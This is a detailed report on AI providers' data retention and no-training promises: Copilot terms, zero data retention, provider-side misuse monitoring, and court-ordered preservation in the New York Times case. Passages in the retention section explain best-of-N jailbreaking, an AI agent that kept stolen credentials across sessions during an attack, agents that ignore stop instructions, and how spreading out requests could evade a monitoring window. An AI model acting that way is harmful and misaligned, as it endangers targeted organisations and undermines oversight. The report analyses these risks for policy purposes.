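GitHub made a similar change to its individual Copilot plans seven months later. Until then, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), GitHub had clearly stated that it wouldn't use data from any plan for training. It gave users about as much notice as Anthropic first had, but didn't make them choose. People on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who hadn't opted out began contributing their interactions to training on 24 April. Doolpa's *GitHub Begins Training Copilot on Free and Pro User Data* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit called the opt-out process a "dark pattern", meaning a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make.

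heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub exempted students and teachers with free access to the Pro plan from the change.

The new terms gave GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train. Those affiliates include Microsoft, which develops its own general models. GitHub promises that an opt-out still applies if it shares the data with an affiliate. In one announcement, it also rules out sharing the data with outside AI model providers, but its summary of the new terms rules out sharing inputs and outputs with them only "for their own independent training". That narrower promise might not rule out sharing for a joint project like the one in which Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5.

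When a user opts out later, GitHub stops collecting their data for training only "from that point forward". Users can ask for deletion, and those in Britain and the European Economic Area, where GitHub also relies on legitimate interest, can object to the processing. GitHub has also said that the list of products under these terms may grow.

GitHub justified the change by saying that real interactions would help its models understand how developers work and catch more bugs. It also said the approach "aligns with established industry practices". That was true, partly because companies such as Anthropic had already changed their terms. Each reversal makes the next one easier to defend, so a company's no-training promise may not last once its competitors train on user data by default.

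Institutions can respond by controlling which accounts their staff use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through university-managed licences. Staff may use a personal plan only if they have turned training off and got prior written approval. This puts most work under commercial terms, but the university still depends on staff with personal accounts to keep training turned off.

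### How long a commercial promise lasts

Commercial customers are better protected against such reversals, though their terms can change too. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms take effect 30 days after it posts them, or sooner if the law changes. They don't apply retroactively, so a lab has good grounds to argue that data it submitted under the prohibition remain protected. The lab can also ask Anthropic to destroy the lab's confidential information, except for automatic backups and records that must be kept by law.

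Anthropic may transfer the agreement without the customer's consent to a buyer of all or substantially all of its business. The buyer would be bound by the same terms but would also inherit the right to amend them for the future. The confidentiality section continues after the agreement ends. The no-training sentence isn't listed among the surviving provisions, but it would probably continue too, because the list also covers anything that must survive to serve its essential purpose.

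A customer whose provider breaks the promise can claim breach of contract, but the compensation may be very small. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. A lab with 25 premium seats under the scientists' offer pays $4,500 a year in seat fees. For a lab that has only free seats and buys no extra usage, the limit is zero. The law may override such limits in some circumstances, such as deliberate wrongdoing, but the lab would have to show that an exception applies.

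Customers also agree to settle disputes by binding arbitration, in Dublin for those in Europe and San Francisco for most others, and give up the right to bring a class action. This makes it hard for labs with small claims to share the cost of proving a breach. Labs can still seek an order to stop the conduct, which may be worth more to them than their fees. Someone who uses Claude only through another company's tool is in a weaker position because her contract is with the toolmaker.

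### What regulators can order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without relying on a customer's contract. In January 2024 it warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises not to train on customers' data, whether they made those promises in terms of service, advertisements or online marketplaces. On that view, Cursor's assurance in its Slack listing could matter even though the listing wasn't a contract.

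In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company might act unfairly or deceptively if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The warning explained how the FTC understood existing law and didn't ban changes to terms. Anthropic and GitHub announced their changes about a month ahead and applied them mainly to new data, so neither change fits the warning well. Anthropic's use of resumed chats comes closest, because those chats can include text that someone wrote under the old promise.

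The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had already closed its photo storage app, Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept photographs after people deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photographs, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photographs and videos.

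In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled government allegations that their weight-loss app for children had collected data from users under 13 without proper parental consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

Those orders applied to products with a narrow purpose, so a company could comply without giving up a system that millions of people used for other things. In a large general model, one tool's usage data might be a tiny share of the training data, and developers have no reliable way to remove only that data's effects from the parameters. The cost of complying with an order would depend heavily on when the data entered training. If the developer had used the data only in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, it could go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage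 and repeat the later training without the data. If it had used the data in pretraining, it might have to retrain the model from scratch, at enormous expense.

An effective order would also have to cover what the developer made from the model or the data. The developer may have trained reward models on the same users' choices and newer models on the first model's answers. Deletion would do little about the fourth channel, because an employee who learned from a user's failed session would still know what to improve. The developer might also have replaced the model by the time the case ended.

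No publicly known FTC order has required a developer to delete a large general model. A regulator seeking deletion would have to show, probably using the developer's own records, that the data went into training, and then persuade the company or a court that deletion was proportionate. The threat of deletion may still deter deliberate breaches, since losing a frontier model would cost a developer far more than refunding a lab's subscription.

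## Zero data retention and the 2026 dispute over it

A regulator can only order a company to delete data it has kept. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards prompts and outputs after answering, so there should be little left to train on or delete. OpenAI and Anthropic offer ZDR to approved organisations that use their models through an API. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models because it wanted to look for misuse across many requests. By the end of November both companies had introduced systems meant to allow that monitoring without the provider keeping customers' text.

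### One request, with and without retention

Suppose the biologist's lab builds its own coding assistant on OpenAI's API, and she sends it her faulty script. OpenAI's servers hold the script in memory while the model processes it. For every token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to write the answer. Automated safety checks examine the exchange, and the answer goes back to the lab. With or without ZDR, the script is in OpenAI's memory in readable form for those few seconds. Metz reports in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI is testing a method called private inference, which would hide the text from the company even during processing.

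Zero data retention changes what OpenAI keeps after it returns an answer. By default, OpenAI copies prompts and responses into abuse monitoring logs, along with the results of its safety checks. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. If the lab's assistant uses the Responses API, one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, the company by default also stores a separate copy of the response for at least 30 days. OpenAI's no-training default for API customers, in force since 1 March 2023, covers these stored copies too.

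With ZDR, OpenAI leaves the script and the answer out of the logs and doesn't store the response, even if the lab's program asks it to. OpenAI may still keep the encrypted keys and values that the model computed from a long script for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, so that the model doesn't have to process the script from scratch if the lab sends it again. If the lab runs a slow job in the background, OpenAI also writes the response to disk for about ten minutes so that the lab's program can collect it.

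Other features require longer storage, so ZDR doesn't cover the data a customer sends through them. Anthropic publishes a list similar to OpenAI's.

| Feature | What OpenAI keeps under ZDR | What Anthropic keeps under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Caching of a recent prompt | Encrypted keys and values, for up to 24 hours | Keys, values and a fingerprint of the prompt, in memory until the cache expires |
| Batches of requests | The job, until the customer deletes it | The job, for 29 days |
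| Uploaded files | The file, until deletion or an expiry date the customer sets | The same |
| Code run on the provider's machines | Working files, until the session expires or the customer deletes them | Working files, for up to 30 days |

Anthropic doesn't block these features for ZDR customers. If a programmer in the lab processes a thousand tables as a batch, Anthropic stores the tables for 29 days and the lab sees no error message. But its API rejects requests for most ineligible features from organisations that Anthropic has set up to handle medical records under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Anthropic could presumably give ZDR customers the same protection.

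Researchers may also assume they have ZDR when they don't. Anthropic turns it on for one organisation account at a time, so a department that opens a new account starts without it. ZDR doesn't cover consumer plans or the ordinary apps on the Team and Enterprise plans. The 10,000 seats Anthropic offered to scientists are on the Team plan, so they come with a no-training clause but not ZDR. A lab that wants ZDR usually has to build a tool on the API or use one that somebody else has built on it.

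Providers can keep data from some requests even when those requests are eligible for ZDR. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, because American law requires it to report such material. A court order or other legal requirement may also oblige a provider to keep data. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session. Like the exception for flagged chats in the consumer terms, this one probably most affects labs that study pathogens or malicious software.

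ZDR is a promise about storage, but it also helps keep usage data out of training. A company that discards the biologist's script within seconds can't add it to a training corpus months later or turn her tests into a task for the next model. Its employees also have no session to study, so ZDR partly closes the fourth channel, which many no-training clauses leave open. A customer with both promises is better protected than one with either alone, because the provider would normally have to break the storage promise before breaking the training promise.

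### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic announced that it would require prompts and outputs from both models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. *Covered models* is its term for models capable enough to need this requirement.

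An organisation could keep ZDR for older models, but to use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, it had to set up a workspace with retention turned on. The API rejected Fable 5 requests from workspaces without retention. The rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic didn't impose the rule on the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines.

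Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. One of its examples was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A safety check that examines each variation separately can use only that variation's wording, while one that compares all 500 can detect the repetition. Misuse of stolen credentials is similarly hard to detect, because each of the thief's requests may look like an employee's.

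Anthropic later described such a case. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the company reported in September that an AI agent used in an operation against roughly 50 organisations had delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

All this makes a good case for keeping some kind of record. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. The case for Anthropic's particular rule is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing that this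 meant 30 days. Anthropic also didn't show that the provider must hold the data, and within three months it announced a design that let the customer hold it.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it had flagged the data or was legally required to keep it.

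Many business customers accepted the argument for monitoring but still couldn't use the models. A bank or law firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers weren't cleared to read them. A hospital research group could easily have the same problem with patient records.

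Anthropic had expected the objections. In a report that Metz quotes, the company predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also warned of real risks to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Training was a smaller part of the dispute. Anthropic had ruled out using the retained data for training or any other purpose unrelated to safety, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. In September it added that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". Outsiders can't check the claim about past training, and the promise about the future was made in a company announcement, which Anthropic could revise more easily than it could get out of a signed contract.

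The 30-day rule still weakened the separation between research work and training. A lab that moved from an older model under ZDR to Fable 5 went from having almost nothing stored to having a month of its work on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company. It then had to rely on the no-training promise without the added protection of there being little data to train on.

### OpenAI's alternative

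OpenAI answered on 19 August by previewing a system called Private Safety Processing. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that some recent releases had "required customers to allow their AI provider to retain sensitive content". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger, writing that some serious risks appear only when several interactions are viewed together, such as when an AI agent carries on after its user has told it to stop.

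In the ZDR version of Private Safety Processing, the customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer sets up and controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If they detect a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI says its staff can't see the content even after a flag. The customer can investigate in its own records and choose to send OpenAI some of the content, for instance to appeal.

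If a week of the biologist's questions about a virus triggered an alert, OpenAI might learn only that the alert came from someone in her lab, that its category was biological, and how severe it was rated. The lab would have to work out which questions triggered it and whether they had an innocent explanation. If they did, the lab could explain the work to OpenAI in its own words or hand over the transcript.

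OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself. In August it said that the customer would control the encryption keys and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Its developer documentation now describes an arrangement called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. OpenAI excludes this content from human review "unless required by applicable law". It doesn't say in the description who holds the keys. To comply with a legal demand for human review without the customer's help, OpenAI would need some way to decrypt the logs.

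For more detail, OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of a technical white paper, which it had promised for September. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that the technical details weren't public when OpenAI announced the system in August. A white paper can help outside engineers find faults in a design, but it can't show them that OpenAI's servers follow the design. According to Gogia, security companies have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep, so the architecture is feasible and the hard part is verification. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, called this kind of safety check "an open area of exploration" in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

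### Anthropic's alternative

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. The system's public beta opened on 23 November.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and responses are still kept for 30 days, but the customer can now keep them in its own cloud account. Suppose the biologist's lab enables all the options. When she sends a request to Fable, the model answers and the usual real-time safety checks apply. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the system then moves her prompt and the answer to the lab's storage at Amazon or Google, where the lab's keys encrypt them, and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The lab decides who may open the files, and its cloud account can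 log each access.

Software supplied by Anthropic then scans the stored transcripts for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or an agent breaking into systems its user never asked it to access. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for these models, told Metz that the cloud service runs the software in "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan lasts fifteen minutes or that it covers fifteen minutes of traffic. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stay within that company's environment.

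If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains the category of harm, the case status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The lab's security staff look up the transcripts, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Turow said the company can't open the related data.

Anthropic doesn't use the material to train models or classifiers, so a lab's conversation that is flagged by mistake shouldn't become training data for Anthropic's safety models, as it could under the consumer terms.

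In the September design, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options, so a lab should check which ones it has turned on. A lab that chose only the storage would hold its own transcripts, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them.

Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that its systems would analyse "a rolling window of traffic", but it didn't give the window's length. Publishing the length could help attackers avoid detection by spreading out their requests, but customers need it to judge how well the monitoring works. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much keeping a month of transcripts improves safety.

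### Who holds the keys, and who can read

Both companies emphasise that customers can hold the encryption keys. OpenAI already offers a customer-key scheme for its workspace products. OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content and uses the customer's master key to encrypt the data key. To read the content, OpenAI's systems send the encrypted data key to the customer's key service for decryption. OpenAI never sees the master key, but the customer must give it permission to have data keys encrypted and decrypted.

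The newer systems may differ in their details, but software that looks for patterns in transcripts has to read them, so it needs some form of permission to decrypt them. A lab can make the stored copy unreadable by withdrawing that permission, though it would probably also lose access to the covered models. Encryption also protects the transcripts from someone who steals the storage without the key. It doesn't control what the scanner does with decrypted text, and it never applied to the original request while the model was processing it.

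The arrangement is also zero retention only for the provider. If the biologist's lab kept no record of its prompts before, it must now keep a month of them. A hacker who breaks into the lab's cloud account could read them, and a court could order the lab to produce them. Gogia says ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank has security staff who can take this on. In a university, the alerts might go to a small central office whose staff can't easily tell dangerous work from ordinary virology. They would have to read a colleague's unpublished ideas to decide.

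Anthropic's design reflects the more than 100 customer organisations that helped to shape it, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important and a quarter of the Fortune 100, the country's largest companies by revenue. Its list of industries includes healthcare and the public sector but not universities. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" beside a customer's other cloud costs. For a small lab, staff time is likely to cost more than storage.

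### What the provider still learns

ZDR covers prompts and outputs, so the provider can still keep other records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR, to enforce its usage policy. ZDR also doesn't apply to usage metrics that an organisation turns on in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI promises to leave "customer content" out of its abuse logs, but it classes the results of its safety checks as metadata derived from that content, so on a natural reading it may keep those results. According to its documentation, OpenAI also collects "system data", including analytics and usage statistics, to run its services.

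The new monitoring systems add to these records. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, and Anthropic receives an alert and what Abdullahi calls "monitoring metadata". Each record reveals little, but a series of biological alerts from one company's account, followed by a sharp rise in its use of the model, could suggest to the provider that the company had started a new project. Even if nobody reads its prompts, a customer that competes with the provider or one of its partners has reason to care about this.

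These records also keep open the fifth training channel, metadata, and they can reveal more about the content than a usage count does. Software could record that users in a given field tend to reject answers that drop unmatched samples, without storing any prompt or output. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this with ZDR traffic. A customer who wants to prevent it needs a contract that says what the provider may use metadata and data derived from prompts for, because "zero" applies only to the stored text.

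### What a customer can check

A customer can check very little with ZDR alone. OpenAI's customers can see which retention setting applies to each of their projects. Anthropic tells customers who are unsure whether they have ZDR to read their contract or ask their account representative. A lab can also test the API, for example by asking OpenAI for an earlier response that the API should not have stored. If the API returns it, something is wrong, but a failed request doesn't prove that no copy exists.

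Customer-controlled storage gives the lab more to inspect. The lab can confirm that transcripts arrive in its account, delete them on schedule, and check the logs for when the scanner read them. Large transfers at unexpected times would be a warning sign. But the biologist's prompt still passes through the provider's servers, and the lab's logs begin only when the transcript reaches its storage. The lab can't tell from them whether the provider deleted its temporary copy, or what the scanner's operator learned from text it was entitled to read. ZDR with customer-controlled storage is therefore partly verifiable, because the lab still depends on the provider's word or an independent auditor for the provider's copy.

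When a cloud company runs the scanner, Anthropic's systems are further from the data. This may be useful to a lab that mainly wants to avoid helping Anthropic improve its next model, if the lab trusts the cloud company to keep the data from Anthropic. Amazon and Google also develop general models, so the lab would need no-training terms from them too.

### How long ZDR lasts

The 30-day rule showed that ZDR can become less useful without any change to an existing contract. Anthropic kept ZDR for older models but excluded new ones. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the list of excluded models had two entries in June, then gained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic can add any model if it thinks the model's capabilities warrant doing so. A lab that insisted on ZDR would keep its protection but fall further behind the best models,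 and it would eventually have to choose again when Anthropic retired the old ones.

The transitional ZDR that Anthropic promised in September is even less dependable. It covers eligible customers' internal business applications for a limited time, and Anthropic may "modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". The word "including" means misuse isn't the only permitted reason. Toolmakers that build on Claude may offer this ZDR to their own business customers after agreeing terms with Anthropic. A researcher who uses such a tool could therefore lose ZDR if either company decided to end it.

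OpenAI has kept similar powers in its current terms. It may declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer after giving written notice, but it doesn't specify how much notice. It would then apply either Private Retention or Safety Retention. Private Retention is the milder, with encrypted logs and no routine human review, and OpenAI can impose it with no condition other than the notice. Safety Retention applies if OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may read it. Neither arrangement permits training, but both can put a lab's text back on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to keep offering ZDR, but under the documentation for that system it can also withdraw ZDR from individual customers.

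Commercial pressure has so far worked in customers' favour. Anthropic changed course after large customers objected and OpenAI offered a more private alternative. Such pressure may not protect a research institute in a later dispute, because an institute buys far less than a bank. Competitors can also move together towards retention, as they did towards training on consumers' data, and a serious attack through a ZDR account would make such a move easier to defend. An institute can prepare by asking for a fixed notice period before ZDR ends and by setting its software to stop sending requests when that period runs out. Otherwise, a programmer who wants the newest model might turn retention on in one workspace, which takes a few clicks in Anthropic's console.

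## The New York Times case: courts, stored chats and inspection of training data

Anthropic chose to keep its customers' text for 30 days, but a court can also force a provider to keep text, even text it has promised to delete. This happened to OpenAI in a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against it and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times accuses OpenAI of copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence is *fair use*, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Other newspapers and several authors filed similar suits, and in 2025 a judicial panel consolidated many of them in a federal court in Manhattan.

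The news organisations wanted evidence from users' chats, which might show ChatGPT reproducing articles, and from the training data, which would show the articles OpenAI had copied.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve every chat. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI hadn't said whether it would. On 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even if the user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

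The next day OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang acknowledged that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users but refused to reconsider, because the deleted chats might differ from the rest. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times' paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats, so a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

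In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Brad Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, listed the customers the order affected. His list doesn't match the division between products whose data OpenAI trains on by default and those whose data it doesn't.

| OpenAI product | Does OpenAI train on it by default? | Did the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes |
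| ChatGPT Team | No | Yes |
| API without ZDR | No | Yes |
| API with ZDR | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

The order didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers of theirs to preserve. Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order didn't cover Enterprise either, but Lightcap doesn't give her reason. One possible reason is that the publishers had complained mainly about deletions from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, though that wouldn't explain why the order included Team and ordinary API customers. A university with an Edu account therefore depended on the scope of one order for its protection, and a judge in another case could set a different scope. A judge could in principle also tell a provider to start recording ZDR traffic, but that is a much bigger demand than telling it to stop deleting.

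In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites. The agreement sets no date for deleting the data already saved.

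Suppose the biologist deleted a chat from her personal account in early June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by July, but under the order it had to put the chat in the segregated store. The chat may still be there if she sent her requests from Boston, but OpenAI no longer has to keep it for this case if she sent them from Edinburgh.

None of this gave OpenAI permission to train on the chats. Lightcap wrote that the order didn't change the no-training default for businesses or consumers' own settings, and that only a "small, audited" legal and security team could open the segregated data. He didn't say who audited the team. OpenAI probably didn't break its contracts, because its deletion promises make an exception for data it is legally required to keep. But users who had counted on deletion as a second protection against training could now rely only on OpenAI's internal access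 rules, which they couldn't inspect.

### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself proposed a sample of 20 million. That is a small fraction of its stored logs, which Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts in the tens of billions. The sample was drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, and OpenAI was to remove identifying details before handing the chats over.

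OpenAI then asked to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. OpenAI (2025) offered n-gram matching as one method, which flags any chat that shares a run of *n* consecutive words (eight, for example) with one of the publishers' articles. This finds copied sentences but can miss a close paraphrase. The publishers would also need the chats without matches to work out how common copying was.

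Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider on 2 December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she thought the removal of identifying details and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, dealt with the privacy risk. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says it complied, using access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats irrelevant to the case. A December memorandum from OpenAI (2025) records that Wang had also ordered it to give the sample to the authors who were suing.

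These chats seem to have come from OpenAI's ordinary records, not from the segregated store. The sample ends in November 2024, and according to Lightcap's statement in October 2025, OpenAI wasn't turning over the segregated data to anyone "at this time". A user's chat could therefore have been disclosed even if the user had never tried to delete it.

Removing identifying details protects a researcher less than it protects most people. If the biologist had described an unpublished experiment to ChatGPT in 2024, OpenAI could have removed her name and email address, but a competitor might still have learned from the experimental design. Her chat was very unlikely to be in the sample, and the people reading the sample were lawyers and experts looking for news articles. The risk to her would be greater in a suit between two drug companies over who had an idea first.

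Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the order "sets a dangerous precedent" that anyone who sues an AI company can demand chats. The warning is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI had chosen the sample size and Stein reviewed Wang's decision only for clear error. But according to OpenAI, Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another case, so stored chats are becoming normal evidence in suits against AI developers.

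### How the publishers searched the training data

OpenAI refused to list the articles it had trained on and invited the publishers to look for them. The conditions of this search are known mainly from a joint letter to the court dated 1 November 2024 (News Plaintiffs, 2024), in which the publishers and OpenAI each gave their side.

OpenAI put several hundred terabytes of text into a storage system for the inspectors and connected it to a virtual machine powerful enough to search the text. The inspectors worked behind firewalls on a secure network. They couldn't install their own programs, so they had to ask OpenAI to do it. OpenAI says it installed hundreds of tools and loaded tens of gigabytes of the publishers' data. The publishers quoted a description of the arrangement as a "very, very tightly controlled environment".

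The publishers began inspecting the training data in October 2024, after months of negotiation over the rules, and counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also complained that OpenAI had refused some software and shut down searches while they were running. OpenAI replied that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with malformed searches and had requested irrelevant software, including some that didn't exist. By 1 November the publishers had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works, but they couldn't say how many more there were.

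Two weeks later, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results on one of two virtual machines, according to a letter from the publishers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers couldn't use it to trace where their articles had gone. The publishers said they had to redo a week's work but had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing any evidence. It said the publishers had requested the configuration change that caused the problem and had been saving their results on a drive meant for temporary files.

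Whoever was at fault, the inspectors were storing their work on machines run by the company they were investigating. An auditor in that position would want to copy search results to its own storage, perhaps after the company had checked the copy for trade secrets.

The publishers also asked the court to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had used for each family of models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that with nearly 20 million works this amounted to almost 500 million separate requests, and said it could not easily find particular content in its own data. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, claiming that an employee's sworn testimony shows it could have searched its training data and chat logs all along, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). The public version of the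 testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders can't judge the claim. OpenAI called the allegations false. In August it denied misrepresenting its ability to search or violating a preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

The judges do not appear to have ruled on the penalties by early December 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that Stein had not yet decided the main question, fair use. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting to hear whether he would settle it without a trial.

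### Could a customer enforce a no-training promise this way?

The inspection shows that outsiders can search a frontier developer's training data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a California order that also made OpenAI produce a GPT-4 training dataset to authors' lawyers. But a customer who suspects that a developer broke its promise would have a harder time than the publishers did.

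She would first need *standing*, the right to bring the claim at all. A publisher can sue anyone who infringes its copyright, whereas a no-training clause normally binds only the company that agreed to it. If the biologist used a tool built on OpenAI's API, the toolmaker would hold OpenAI's promise. She might own the copyright in her script, but that would help her little if the courts decide that training is fair use. (Such a decision wouldn't by itself release a company from a contract not to train.)

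American federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete harm. In November 2024 a judge dismissed claims by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they hadn't shown one. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that an appeals court revived two media companies' claims against OpenAI on 4 December 2026. These are probably the same two companies. Their argument depended on copyright law, and it is unclear how much it would help someone whose script made a model very slightly better.

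A customer would also need some evidence of a breach first, because courts don't usually open a company's records to a plaintiff who only suspects one. The publishers could point to ChatGPT's answers, but she would probably need a leak from an employee or a model that repeated her unpublished text. Customers who have agreed to arbitration, as Anthropic's commercial customers have, usually get less access to the other side's records than a court would allow.

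The cost would stop most labs anyway. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its court fights with AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). That sum covers much more than the inspection, and a dispute over one contract should be far cheaper. Still, at an assumed $500 an hour and eight hours a day, the publishers' first 27 person-days of inspection would have cost $108,000. The lab with 25 premium Claude seats could recover at most $4,500 under Anthropic's ordinary liability limit.

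OpenAI offered the publishers only the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models. That was sensible for news articles, but a developer is at least as likely to use a customer's work in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To check a no-training promise, an inspector would need the datasets from those stages, the data behind the reward models, and the tasks used to train and test coding agents. Searching for the biologist's words wouldn't find a comparison stored as a score, so the developer would have to record where each dataset came from and keep those records long after training had finished.

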